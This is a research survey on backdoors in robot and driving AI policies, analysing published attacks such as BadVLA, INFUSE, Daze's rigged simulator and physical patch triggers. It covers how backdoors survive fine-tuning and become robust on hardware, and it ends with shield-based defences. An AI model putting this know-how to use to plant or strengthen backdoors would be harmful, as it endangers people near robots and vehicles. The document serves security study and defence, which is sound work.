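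The scoring may also underestimate the other two attacks. An attack counts as successful on the main measure if the first movement in the model's output is close enough to the attacker's target, but BadVLA has no target movement. On cube sorting, a detector set to flag about 10% of normal outputs flagged 98% of BadVLA's triggered ones. The trigger therefore changed the robot's movements almost every time, even though the measured success rate was only 38%.

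SilentDrift relies on small errors that add up over many movements, so a score based on the first movement could easily miss the effect. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that the backdoor did not take hold with 2% of the data altered, although the trigger did shift the overall distribution of the model's movements. They may be right, but only a closed-loop test, the kind that produced SilentDrift's original results, could show whether the arm would have missed its target.

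### Does the backdoor survive the user's own training?

Someone who downloads a robot model usually fine-tunes it for their own robot and tasks. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations might erase a backdoor, although the one in *BadVLA* survived further training on a different LIBERO suite.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, got a very different result. They planted backdoors in general models, then fine-tuned them on clean data as a user would. They also designed their own attack, INFUSE, to survive this. Success here means the drop in completed tasks when the trigger appears, calculated with BadVLA's formula:

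| Model and setting | BadVLA after clean training | INFUSE after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

INFUSE hides the backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements. Backdoors in the parts that changed most had a success rate of only 10.8% after fine-tuning.

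This doesn't fully explain why BadVLA faded, because BadVLA hides its backdoor in the layer that passes image features to the language model, one of the parts that Zhou, Wei and colleagues found to be stable. A possible explanation is that the BadVLA researchers kept this layer frozen during the later training, as they did when they first built the backdoor, but they don't say. A user who doesn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to freeze that layer, so a test with it frozen would overstate how well the backdoor survives.

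The evidence for INFUSE is also limited. Zhou, Wei and colleagues chose where to hide the backdoor by measuring changes on real-robot data and on the same four LIBERO suites that they later used for testing, so their claim that it survives any fine-tuning goes beyond what they tested. Even with a clean model, the real arm completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The INFUSE trigger lowered the backdoored model's rate from 28.3% to 5.3%, which is a large relative drop but only 23 percentage points.

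Huang and colleagues trained the model further on clean data from the tasks it already knew. The share of triggered runs in which the model completed the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Normal performance also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the robot had become less capable.

In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark so that a developer can recognise a stolen model. The watermark is meant to survive fine-tuning, and they report that it remains detectable afterwards. But they detect it by replacing parts of the model with specially trained ones, which can pick up traces too weak to change how a robot moves. The result is therefore not evidence that a harmful action would survive fine-tuning.

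### Is the threat realistic?

These attacks matter outside research only if robot makers use parts from people they can't trust, a few altered samples are enough to plant a backdoor, the backdoor lasts until the robot is in use, and the attacker prefers it to simpler sabotage.

Researchers generally assume that developers use untrusted parts. Zhou and colleagues point to VLAs' reliance on uncurated datasets, and Sun, Wang and colleagues write that people increasingly share and adapt trained models. These descriptions of research practice are plausible, but they don't measure what deployed robots contain. Sun, Wang and colleagues also note that many companies keep their models closed. A company that records its own demonstrations and trains its own model avoids most of the entry points in the table, although an employee could still plant a backdoor.

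The claim that a few poisoned samples are enough is well supported for small fine-tuning sets. On a real arm, Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations per task alongside 200 clean ones, and the attack worked in more than half of the triggered trials. At the same rate of about 1%, an attacker would have to poison about 9,700 of the 970,000 demonstrations used to train OpenVLA. These experiments don't show whether a handful would be enough in a dataset that large.

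Whether a backdoor needs to survive later training depends on who the attacker is. INFUSE suggests that someone who publishes a model can make a backdoor last, but they have to persuade people to download the model. Someone who adds demonstrations to the user's final training set doesn't need the backdoor to survive later training, but has less control over whether the model learns it. It would be a mistake to assume that one attacker has both the easy access of a data contributor and the high success rates of someone who controls the training.

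The argument is weakest on whether an attacker would bother with a backdoor. To stop a robot from doing its job, it may be enough to cover its camera or move the objects it needs. Adversarial patches don't require access to training either. In *AttackVLA*'s simulated tests, two such attacks made OpenVLA fail every run, but they are less reliable on some other models. On π0-fast, the best adversarial attack succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, compared with more than 93% for the backdoor attacks BadVLA and TabVLA.

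A backdoor has a clearer advantage when the attacker wants a particular harmful action, or wants many machines with the same policy to respond to the same object. It can also make sabotage look like a malfunction. The 2024 review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reported no known poisoning incidents outside research. The lack of reports is some evidence that attackers have preferred other methods, but investigators could also mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary fault.

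## Whether triggers survive the move from simulation to hardware

Most success rates for backdoored robots come from simulators, so they leave open whether the same triggers would work on real machines. Three differences can get in the way:

- Appearance: a real camera adds noise and blur, and real light changes how the trigger looks.
- Viewpoint: a moving machine sees the trigger from angles and distances that may not match those in training.
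- Dynamics: real motors, wheels and joints don't respond exactly as simulated ones do, and many robots run software that limits or smooths each command before it reaches the motors.

A trigger that works in simulation may fail on hardware because differences in appearance and viewpoint change what the robot's sensors record, so the policy may not respond to the trigger. Differences in dynamics change how the policy's commands turn into movement, so even if the policy responds to the trigger and outputs the attacker's action, the robot may do something else.

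### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

The early evidence on physical triggers comes from image classifiers, which only have to cope with changes in appearance and viewpoint because they don't control movement. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. In most of them, the volunteer wore one of seven triggers: coloured stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings or one of two temporary tattoos. They then trained face-recognition networks to identify anyone wearing a given trigger as one particular person.

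With a quarter of the training images altered, six of the seven triggers worked at least 98% of the time on one common network. The earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the network relies mostly on the face and earrings hang beside it. They worked 99% of the time when placed on the face. Sunglasses dropped from 99% to 81% when moved off the face.

Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally. Real sunglasses and bandanas set off these backdoors about as often as pasted ones did. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor with artificial images and trigger it with a real object, as a backdoor planted in simulation requires.

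However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, with the same people, objects and phone camera. Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, object that the volunteers faced the camera at a convenient distance. They photographed a person with a black square 6 cm wide stuck to the forehead. The attack succeeded 91% of the time in photographs taken under easy conditions but only 5% of the time under difficult ones, which varied in angle, distance and light.

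They then repeated the attack, but randomly rotated, resized, brightened and blurred the triggered images with noise during training. The success rate in difficult conditions rose to 78%. Each figure is an average over five attacks with 20 photographs each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The difficult photographs varied in several ways at once, so it is unclear whether appearance or viewpoint lowered the success rate more. With the basketball trigger for object detectors, distance alone roughly halved the success rate.

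### A simulator that plants the backdoor

People who train robots by reinforcement learning often use a simulator that someone else wrote. The simulator receives an action and returns the next state, while the user's code calculates the reward. Earlier attacks had to read or change the rewards, so a malicious simulator developer couldn't carry out those attacks. Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze that does neither.

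The rigged simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state. What it does next depends on the policy's response:

1. If the policy chooses the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the policy continues from there.
2. If the policy chooses anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead.

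Random actions make a robot swerve, fall over or drop things, and the user's own code gives it a low reward for doing so. The policy learns that obeying the trigger costs nothing and ignoring it costs a lot. Obeying is worth V(π, s), the long-run reward the policy normally expects from state s. Ignoring the trigger is worth the average of Q(π, s, a′) over random actions a′, or less if the random actions continue. Here Q is the expected long-run reward after taking a′ in state s. Obeying is better whenever

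V(π, s) > average of Q(π, s, a′)

The simulator also omits the real consequences of the target action. If that action is to accelerate into a junction, for example, the simulator never produces the resulting crash, so the policy does not learn to avoid it.

The argument assumes that acting at random is never part of the best policy for the user's task. This is reasonable for a robot, which rarely does well by moving at random. From this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems. First, any policy that is optimal in the rigged simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. Second, any such policy is also optimal for the user's real task when no trigger is present. The second follows largely from the first, because a policy that always takes the target action when triggered never faces the random actions, and the rest of its training is the same as in an unrigged simulator.

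In theory, an attacker doesn't have to choose between success and stealth, but in practice training finds good policies rather than optimal ones. The theorems also apply only inside the simulator, so they don't show that a real camera would pick up the trigger.

### Results inside the simulator

Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze on three standard simulated bodies, where the trigger was an extra number added to the state. The backdoored policies took the target action in 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered states. On four Atari games, where the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, the rate was 97.6% to 99.9%.

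Daze was then tested on simulated versions of two tasks for real robots. In Intersection, a wheeled robot has to wait for another robot before it crosses a junction, and the target action is to accelerate straight ahead. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the target action is to accelerate while turning sharply left. The table compares Daze with two older attacks, SleeperNets and TrojDRL, which read and change the rewards. All the figures come from simulation.

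| Attack | Intersection: target action taken | Intersection: normal reward | Waiter: target action taken | Waiter: normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 238.4 | – | 441.3 |
| Daze | 92.3% | 226.7 | 93.2% | 392.7 |
| SleeperNets | 99.8% | 158.6 | 74.5% | 404.3 |
| TrojDRL | 65.5% | 223.8 | 5.4% | 375.4 |

Here an attack succeeds if each part of the policy's action is within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the percentages count actions, not crashes. SleeperNets beat Daze on Intersection, but it damaged normal performance so much that a user would probably notice. Daze reduced the normal reward by only 5% on Intersection and 11% on Waiter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because they were designed for short lists of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones.

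The simulator showed the trigger in 1% of time steps and used random actions in another 2.3% (Intersection) or 1.7% (Waiter). A user who compared the policy's commands with the robot's movements might notice the mismatch, but Rathbun and colleagues argue that the user could mistake the attack for the disturbances that many simulators deliberately add to images and movements during training. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators because users can check the code.

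### The same policies on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues ran the Intersection policy on a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, and the Waiter policy on a Fetch, a larger wheeled robot with an arm. In both cases the trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling.

In a video, the TurtleBot begins to stop for the other robot, then sees the foam and drives into it. The Fetch normally moves slowly enough to keep the ball on the plate, but with the foam in view it turns left, hits a wall and drops the ball. The researchers recorded each robot's speed and turning rate during two runs per task. With the trigger present, the TurtleBot accelerated and hardly ever turned, while the Fetch turned almost only to the left.

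This is good evidence that a backdoor from a simulator can work on a real robot. But Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware, and the 92.3% and 93.2% figures don't measure it. They also show no run in which an untampered policy sees the foam. An unfamiliar object might confuse any policy, although it would be a strange coincidence if the confusion produced the attacker's action on both robots.

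The tests were also easier than most real settings. The researchers made the real and simulated rooms nearly the same size, with plain walls. The robots used depth cameras, which record distances rather than colours, so lighting and paint mattered less than they would with an ordinary camera. During training, the trigger varied slightly in position, size and depth values, but it's unclear how much this helped because there was no comparison without it. Differences in dynamics probably mattered little too, since driving forwards or turning hard doesn't require precise control.

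### A printed patch on the floor

Rathbun and colleagues describe their result as the first reinforcement-learning backdoor to work on a real robot, as far as they know. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had released a similar result a month earlier in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, and theirs includes hardware success rates. They trained navigation policies in simulation and ran them on a TurtleBot3 with a colour camera and a LiDAR. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviours were to turn left, turn right, stop, or drive straight at an obstacle.

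The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on the real robot. Three older attacks succeeded between 21.3% and 57.0% of the time. To find out what made the difference, Huang, Ye and colleagues removed parts of their method and tested the resulting policies on the same robot:

| Training | Attack success | Normal task success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch instead of many generated ones | 43.4% | 86.0% |
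| No random changes to the patch's size, brightness or visibility | 56.7% | 88.5% |

In the full method, an image generator produced many versions of the patch, so the policy was trained to respond to a family of patches. Both kinds of variation mattered a great deal to the trigger, but leaving them out hardly affected the normal task. A policy can therefore work well in the real world and still fail to recognise its trigger there. This makes sense, because nearly all of the training covers the normal task and only a small part includes the trigger.

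Huang, Ye and colleagues give two explanations for why the older attacks did badly. In one version of the paper, they blame the robot's control software, which weakens sudden or dangerous actions by limiting speed, smoothing movements and avoiding collisions. In another, they blame the LiDAR readings, which the attacker can't control and which change from run to run while the patch stays the same. Testing the same policies without the control software would help to separate the two explanations, but the software was on in every hardware test. They also don't report the number of trials or the success rates in simulation, so their results don't show how much less often the attacks succeed on hardware.

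### BackdoorVLA in simulation and on a real arm

*AttackVLA* tests attacks on robot arms in both settings. Its own attack, BackdoorVLA, uses two triggers together, an object in view and the word "magic" in the instruction. When both are present, the arm should carry out a different task from start to finish. In simulation, with 4% of the demonstrations altered, it did so 75.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast. (The paper's introduction gives 43% for π0-fast, but its main table gives 48.2%.)

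For the hardware tests, the researchers used π0-fast on a seven-joint Franka arm. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained two backdoored models, one to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin and the other to put it on the plate. They also tested TabVLA, which opens the gripper, and an adversarial patch called TMA, which makes an untampered model fail.

| Attack on π0-fast | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
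|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | Arm completes the attacker's task | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| TabVLA, visual trigger (red dot in simulation, blue cube on the real arm) | Arm stops responding | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| TMA patch | Arm fails its own task | 24.8% | 42.5% |

The table doesn't measure whether BackdoorVLA becomes less effective on real hardware, because the researchers didn't move any policy from the simulator to the arm. They collected new demonstrations on the real arm and trained new models on them, using different tasks and replacing the popcorn container with a blue cube as the trigger object. The simulated results range from 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal to 82.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, so the closeness of their average to 50% is probably a coincidence.

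*AttackVLA* also doesn't say whether its 200 real trials were for each attack or in total. If each attack had 200, BackdoorVLA's true success rate is probably between 43% and 57%. If each had only 40, the range is about 35% to 65%. DropVLA's real-arm test used 200 trials and had the same trigger, type of arm and success rate as TabVLA's. The two papers may describe the same experiment, in which case 200 would be the number for each attack.

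The word in BackdoorVLA's trigger may explain part of the gap between its 50% and TabVLA's 20%. A word in the instruction doesn't pass through the camera, so light and viewing angle can't affect it. In simulation, the word alone worked better than the object alone on all three models, averaging 66.7% versus 46.2%. *AttackVLA* doesn't test the word and the object separately on the real arm, so BackdoorVLA's 50% is weak evidence that physical objects make reliable triggers.

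Some of BackdoorVLA's failures probably come from the arm rather than the trigger. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 60.0% of their normal tasks on the real arm, compared with 75.5% in simulation. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' real trials, the arm completed the attacker's task 57.5% of the time and the normal one 60.0% of the time. In both studies, the real arm completed the attacker's task nearly as often as the normal one. If an untampered arm fails about 40% of its tasks anyway, the 42.5% failure rate with TMA's patch means the patch did almost nothing.

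### Does the gap protect users?

Most users of VLAs train the robot on demonstrations from the real machine, so they aren't protected even if triggers planted in simulation often fail on hardware. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested this case on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the arms, and the researchers altered five recordings, or 10%. The backdoor was meant to make the arm drop a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it.

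With an ordinary workshop object as the trigger, the attack worked in 36 of 40 runs across both arms and two tasks. Without the trigger, the arms completed their task in 37 of 40 runs. Industrial arms limit speed, torque and joint position, and their controllers may cut short or reject a movement that exceeds those limits. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues therefore kept the altered movements within the limits, which is easy when the aim is only to open a gripper. Each combination of arm and task had only ten runs, and the trigger stayed in one part of an overhead camera's view, so the results provide little evidence about how changes of viewpoint would affect the attack.

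For policies trained in a simulator, the gap between simulation and hardware offers some protection against a careless attacker. A single fixed patch worked less than half the time on the TurtleBot3. But users want to close the gap so that their robots work. A common method is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's colours, textures, lighting and camera position during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, explain that with enough variety, the real world may look like just another variation. Their network, trained only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

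An attacker can make a trigger more robust by applying the same method to it. Randomly varying the trigger raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 78% in the face-recognition test and from 56.7% to 83.5% on the TurtleBot3. No one appears to have tested whether a user's own domain randomisation has this effect on a backdoor planted by someone else. It plausibly would if the simulator adds the trigger before the user's software varies the whole image, because the trigger would then vary too. But randomisation could also weaken the backdoor, since added noise might hide a faint trigger, and random shapes that resemble the trigger could teach the policy to ignore it. Training the same policy in a rigged simulator with and without randomisation, then running both versions on a real robot, would answer the question.

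Users can randomise the dynamics too. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes policies that earlier researchers trained with varied dynamics and then moved to real robots. Nobody seems to have tested whether this randomisation makes a triggered action more reliable. It would probably matter little for a simple action such as full throttle, but more for picking up an object and placing it somewhere else.

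Even an unreliable trigger can be dangerous if robots encounter it often, as when an attacker leaves an object where they pass every day. If a trigger works only 20% of the time, as in the real-arm test of TabVLA, and each encounter is independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten encounters is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In practice the encounters wouldn't be fully independent, because a patch in a dark corner might fail every time.

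## What one triggered action does in a closed loop

A triggered action can be harmless even when the trigger works perfectly, depending on how much room the machine has left to correct itself and what its policy does next.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which some controller can still avoid harm. If x(t) is the machine's state at time t and H is the set of harmful states, then

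R = {x(0) : some sequence of controls keeps x(t) out of H at all later times}

Control engineers also call R the viability kernel, as in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). When the harm is a collision, roboticists call the states outside R *Inevitable Collision States*, after the paper that defined them. *The region of inevitable collision*, a page of Steven LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a robot vehicle that is 2 m from a wall and heading toward it at 100 km/h. No braking or steering can prevent the collision.

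For a car that can only brake, the boundary is easy to calculate. At speed v, with maximum braking b and a gap d to a stationary obstacle, the state is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/2b

A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 64.3 m to stop. Suppose it is exactly that far from an obstacle when a trigger makes it accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds before it brakes. It covers 3.01 m in that time, and its slightly higher speed adds 0.86 m to its braking distance. It is now 3.87 m short of the distance it needs, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 7 × 3.87) ≈ 7.4 m/s. The acceleration adds little to the impact speed, which would still have been 6.5 m/s if the car had just kept its speed for 0.1 seconds. The failure to brake also mattered more than the acceleration in the ring-road crash.

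With 10 m to spare, the same step is harmless. The table compares other cases, all with full braking afterwards:

| Distance when the trigger acts | Duration of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64.3 m | 0.1 s | Hits the obstacle at 7.4 m/s |
| 74.3 m | 0.1 s | Stops 6.1 m short |
| 74.3 m | 0.5 s | Hits the obstacle at 11.6 m/s |
| 150 m | 1 s | Stops 45.9 m short |

The timing of a triggered action matters more than its duration, because a tenth of a second at the boundary is worse than a full second far from it. Duration still matters, since one second of acceleration uses up about 40 m of margin.

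A car travelling at 30 m/s shouldn't normally get as close as 64.3 m, because a planner that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², would start braking 150 m away. A backdoor would have to suppress braking for 2.9 seconds for the car to reach the 64.3 m boundary at full speed. One wrong step is therefore enough to cause a crash only if something else, such as a car cutting in, has already shortened the gap to about 64.3 m.

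*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) states as a general rule that any control is safe as long as the system isn't at the boundary of the unsafe region. But the definition of R requires only that some controller could avoid the harm, and a backdoored policy with the trigger still in view is not that controller. The distance to the boundary is also hard to judge, because LaValle knows of no practical way to calculate the boundary accurately for complicated systems.

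### How often the moment is critical

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured how often a brief error is dangerous by corrupting the software of two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, in simulation. They defined the safety margin as the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop.

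In several weeks of tests, 5,000 random faults caused no hazard. This is weak evidence of safety, because only 1.93% of the random single-bit faults changed the car's commands at all. From 98,400 possible faults, a targeted search selected 561 that looked dangerous, and 460 of those caused a hazard. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, or 0.9%. In one of these scenes, the car was travelling at 33.5 m/s when another car moved into its lane and cut its margin from 20 m to 2 m. A throttle fault at that moment made a crash unavoidable.

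Jha and colleagues say most brief errors disappear because the systems recalculate everything 60 to 100 times a second and smooth their outputs, and because most scenes contain nothing close enough to hit. Recalculation offers less protection against a backdoor, because each new calculation uses an input that still contains the trigger.

Attacks on the inputs of untampered policies also show how much timing matters. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that one wrong steering command at a critical moment, typically near a corner, usually made a simulated racing car crash or lose control. An earlier method, which tended to attack on straight stretches, had to alter about 80 of 400 steps for the same effect. In *Less is More* (2024), altering three or four steps caused collisions in more than 70% of simulated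 drives in most settings. Without an attack, the collision rate reached 32% in one setting but was much lower in most.

These attackers could choose the exact step for the trigger, while someone who leaves an object by the road can choose only the place, such as the approach to a junction. But some triggers need no timing because they are also the obstacle. The rider in the yellow helmet and the grey bin in the car's path are both in view when the car is running out of room to stop.

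### When a small error grows

A triggered action can cause harm even if it doesn't happen at a critical moment. Suppose a trigger makes a car turn slightly and then disappears from view. The car is now at an odd angle near the edge of its lane, a position that recordings of good driving rarely include. The policy may respond badly and move the car into a position that is even rarer in those recordings.

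Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound assumes that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, and it applies to policies trained only on states the expert visited.

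The bound grows with the square of T because the policy makes about Tε mistakes along the expert's path, and after each one it might incur the full cost for up to T steps. At ten decisions a second and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 over ten seconds and 40 over twenty. This bound is a worst case, though the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

The bound also can't be applied directly to a backdoor, because the expert's states don't contain the trigger and ε therefore doesn't include triggered mistakes. The same reasoning still gives a limit for a single triggered action. If the action happens at step t, it can spoil at most T − t + 1 steps, including step t. The worst case therefore grows linearly with the time left, not quadratically.

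How close the outcome comes to this worst case depends on whether the machine can get back on course. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs only a few steps to recover, u is small and the extra term grows in proportion to T. In this bound, though, ε is the error rate on the states that the learned policy reaches. To keep it low, developers can let the policy drive and have an expert label the correct action in each state. Training on those labels might also teach a backdoored policy to recover once the trigger has gone, although it wouldn't prevent the triggered action.

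In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the error of behavioural cloning can grow linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically, or not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range. Their main assumptions are that training uses the logarithmic loss and that the network can represent the expert.

The worst case is more severe for continuous actions such as steering and arm movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which the error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though disturbances to the systems themselves die out. In their simulated example, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the policies' corrections amplified the error. The exponential result applies to smooth policies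 that are deterministic or add only simple noise. More varied demonstrations reduced the problem, and so did action chunks, although chunks also allow the gradual drift in *SilentDrift* to build up between camera images.

### When feedback corrects it

A simple model shows what separates the two outcomes. If each correction multiplies the error by k, then after n steps an initial error e₀ becomes

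eₙ = kⁿe₀

Suppose a triggered action pushes a car 0.5 m to one side, and the policy's response then multiplies that offset by k at each step. After 20 steps, the car is only 6 cm off if k = 0.9, but 3.4 m off, about a lane's width, if k = 1.1.

Feedback can correct an error only if the policy detects it and responds properly, and a backdoored policy may do neither while the trigger is still in view.

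### What recorded data can't measure

An open-loop test leaves out everything that happens after the first output. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such a test can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. The test can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a triggered action.

An attack's success rate overstates the harm when it includes outputs that would never have led to a crash. Shuai and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 units (apparently metres) ahead of the car when the car should have yielded, so a plan to creep forward and stop well short of a rider would count. A trajectory forecast can count as a success even if no car could follow it, because the attacker's chosen path is only a model's output, as Messaoud and colleagues note.

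Testing a policy on recorded driving understates the harm when small errors accumulate. Each recorded frame puts the car back on the human driver's path, so the policy never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The other drivers in the recording also don't react to the policy's actions.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) develops an attack on recorded drives, then tests it in closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator. The attack falsifies data that one car shares with another, rather than using a backdoor. When the false data made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane, the victim car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still moving at 22 km/h when it was about 0.6 m, or 0.1 seconds, from the vehicle. Another version of the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads.

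Comparisons of untampered driving models suggest that the choice of open-loop score matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published rankings, with the following results:

| Open-loop score | Models | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress | 8 | 0.90 |
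| NAVSIM's collision check alone | 8 | 0.45 |

A good distance measure would have a correlation close to −1, because smaller errors should mean better driving. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score.

The weak result for the collision check is less alarming. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so they differed little. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, which is partly why SafeDrive came only fifth despite having the best collision result. A measure can therefore correlate highly with the closed-loop score without correlating highly with harm.

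On harder scenes, tests on recorded data can at least reveal a very poor driver. In *DriveE2E* (2025), VAD matched the human paths best, while UniAD drove best in closed loop. AD-MLP, a simple network that plans without sensing the road, came last in both tests. But all of these comparisons average over many scenes, and a backdoor could cause a fatal crash in one triggered scene while barely changing the average.

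### Backdoor studies that count collisions

No study seems to report collision rates for a backdoored neural driving policy in CARLA or nuPlan, another common closed-loop test. The closest evidence comes from simpler simulators. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* tested complete drives in MetaDrive, but its main measure, whether the car reaches its destination, doesn't separate crashes from other failures.

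Yu and Liu counted crashes in a simulator where the other cars follow standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. On the highway and on a two-way road, the backdoored car crashed an average of 2.3 to 4.4 seconds after the trigger. Without the trigger, it crashed in only 2% to 4% of runs on those roads. The attackers had trained the backdoor to stay active for a set period after the trigger manoeuvre ended, so the triggered crashes probably resulted from several wrong actions rather than one.

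One small test used a full-sized vehicle. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten trials with a visual trigger, but always stopped in time without it. With so few trials, the true collision rate with the trigger could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The researchers had also adapted the vehicle's functions to respond to high-level instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the vendor's own driving software.

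### Wrong words and slow machines

A wrong text answer usually does nothing until someone acts on it, so the reader has time to check it. A moving car doesn't allow that time, because at 30 m/s it travels 45 m in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react. There is also no time to check text that software carries out immediately, as it can with a language-model planner.

Some physical actions are slow enough for a person to notice and stop. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) describes backdoors that trap a robot in one area, send it to the wrong place or make it waste energy by going back and forth. The attackers required the robot to keep avoiding obstacles so that nothing would block the behaviour they wanted. An owner who noticed the robot going back and forth could switch it off and lose only time and battery charge, although a delay could be serious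 if the robot was carrying medicine.

Low speed also shrinks the region where a collision is inevitable. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre. If it brakes 0.1 seconds too late to avoid an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* proposes that a robot with a limited view must be at rest if a collision happens, which is a weaker standard than avoiding every collision. But a slow machine can still do something irreversible. If an arm holding a cup 1 m above a hard floor opens its gripper, the cup lands in less than half a second.

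## Shields and backup controllers around an untrusted policy

Runtime assurance protects a machine from its own policy by putting a small, trusted component, called a shield, between the policy and the motors. The shield passes on actions that keep the machine in the recoverable set and replaces those that don't. Engineers have to verify only the shield, which is much simpler than a neural network. They also don't need to know the backdoor's trigger, because the shield checks only where an action leads.

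*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The paper says a verified system of this kind keeps a machine safe whatever the main controller does. It also says such a system shouldn't replace all confidence in the main controller, but a buyer can have little confidence in a policy that might contain a backdoor.

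### Simplex: a monitor, a switch and a backup

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which combines a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the backup and the main controller. One version works like this:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. From that state, the monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over.
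4. If the backup would avoid harm and bring the machine to a safe state, such as standing still, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over now.

The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state from which the backup controller works, so the backup can always take over at the next step. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup doesn't have to perform the policy's task. For a car, it may only need to brake.

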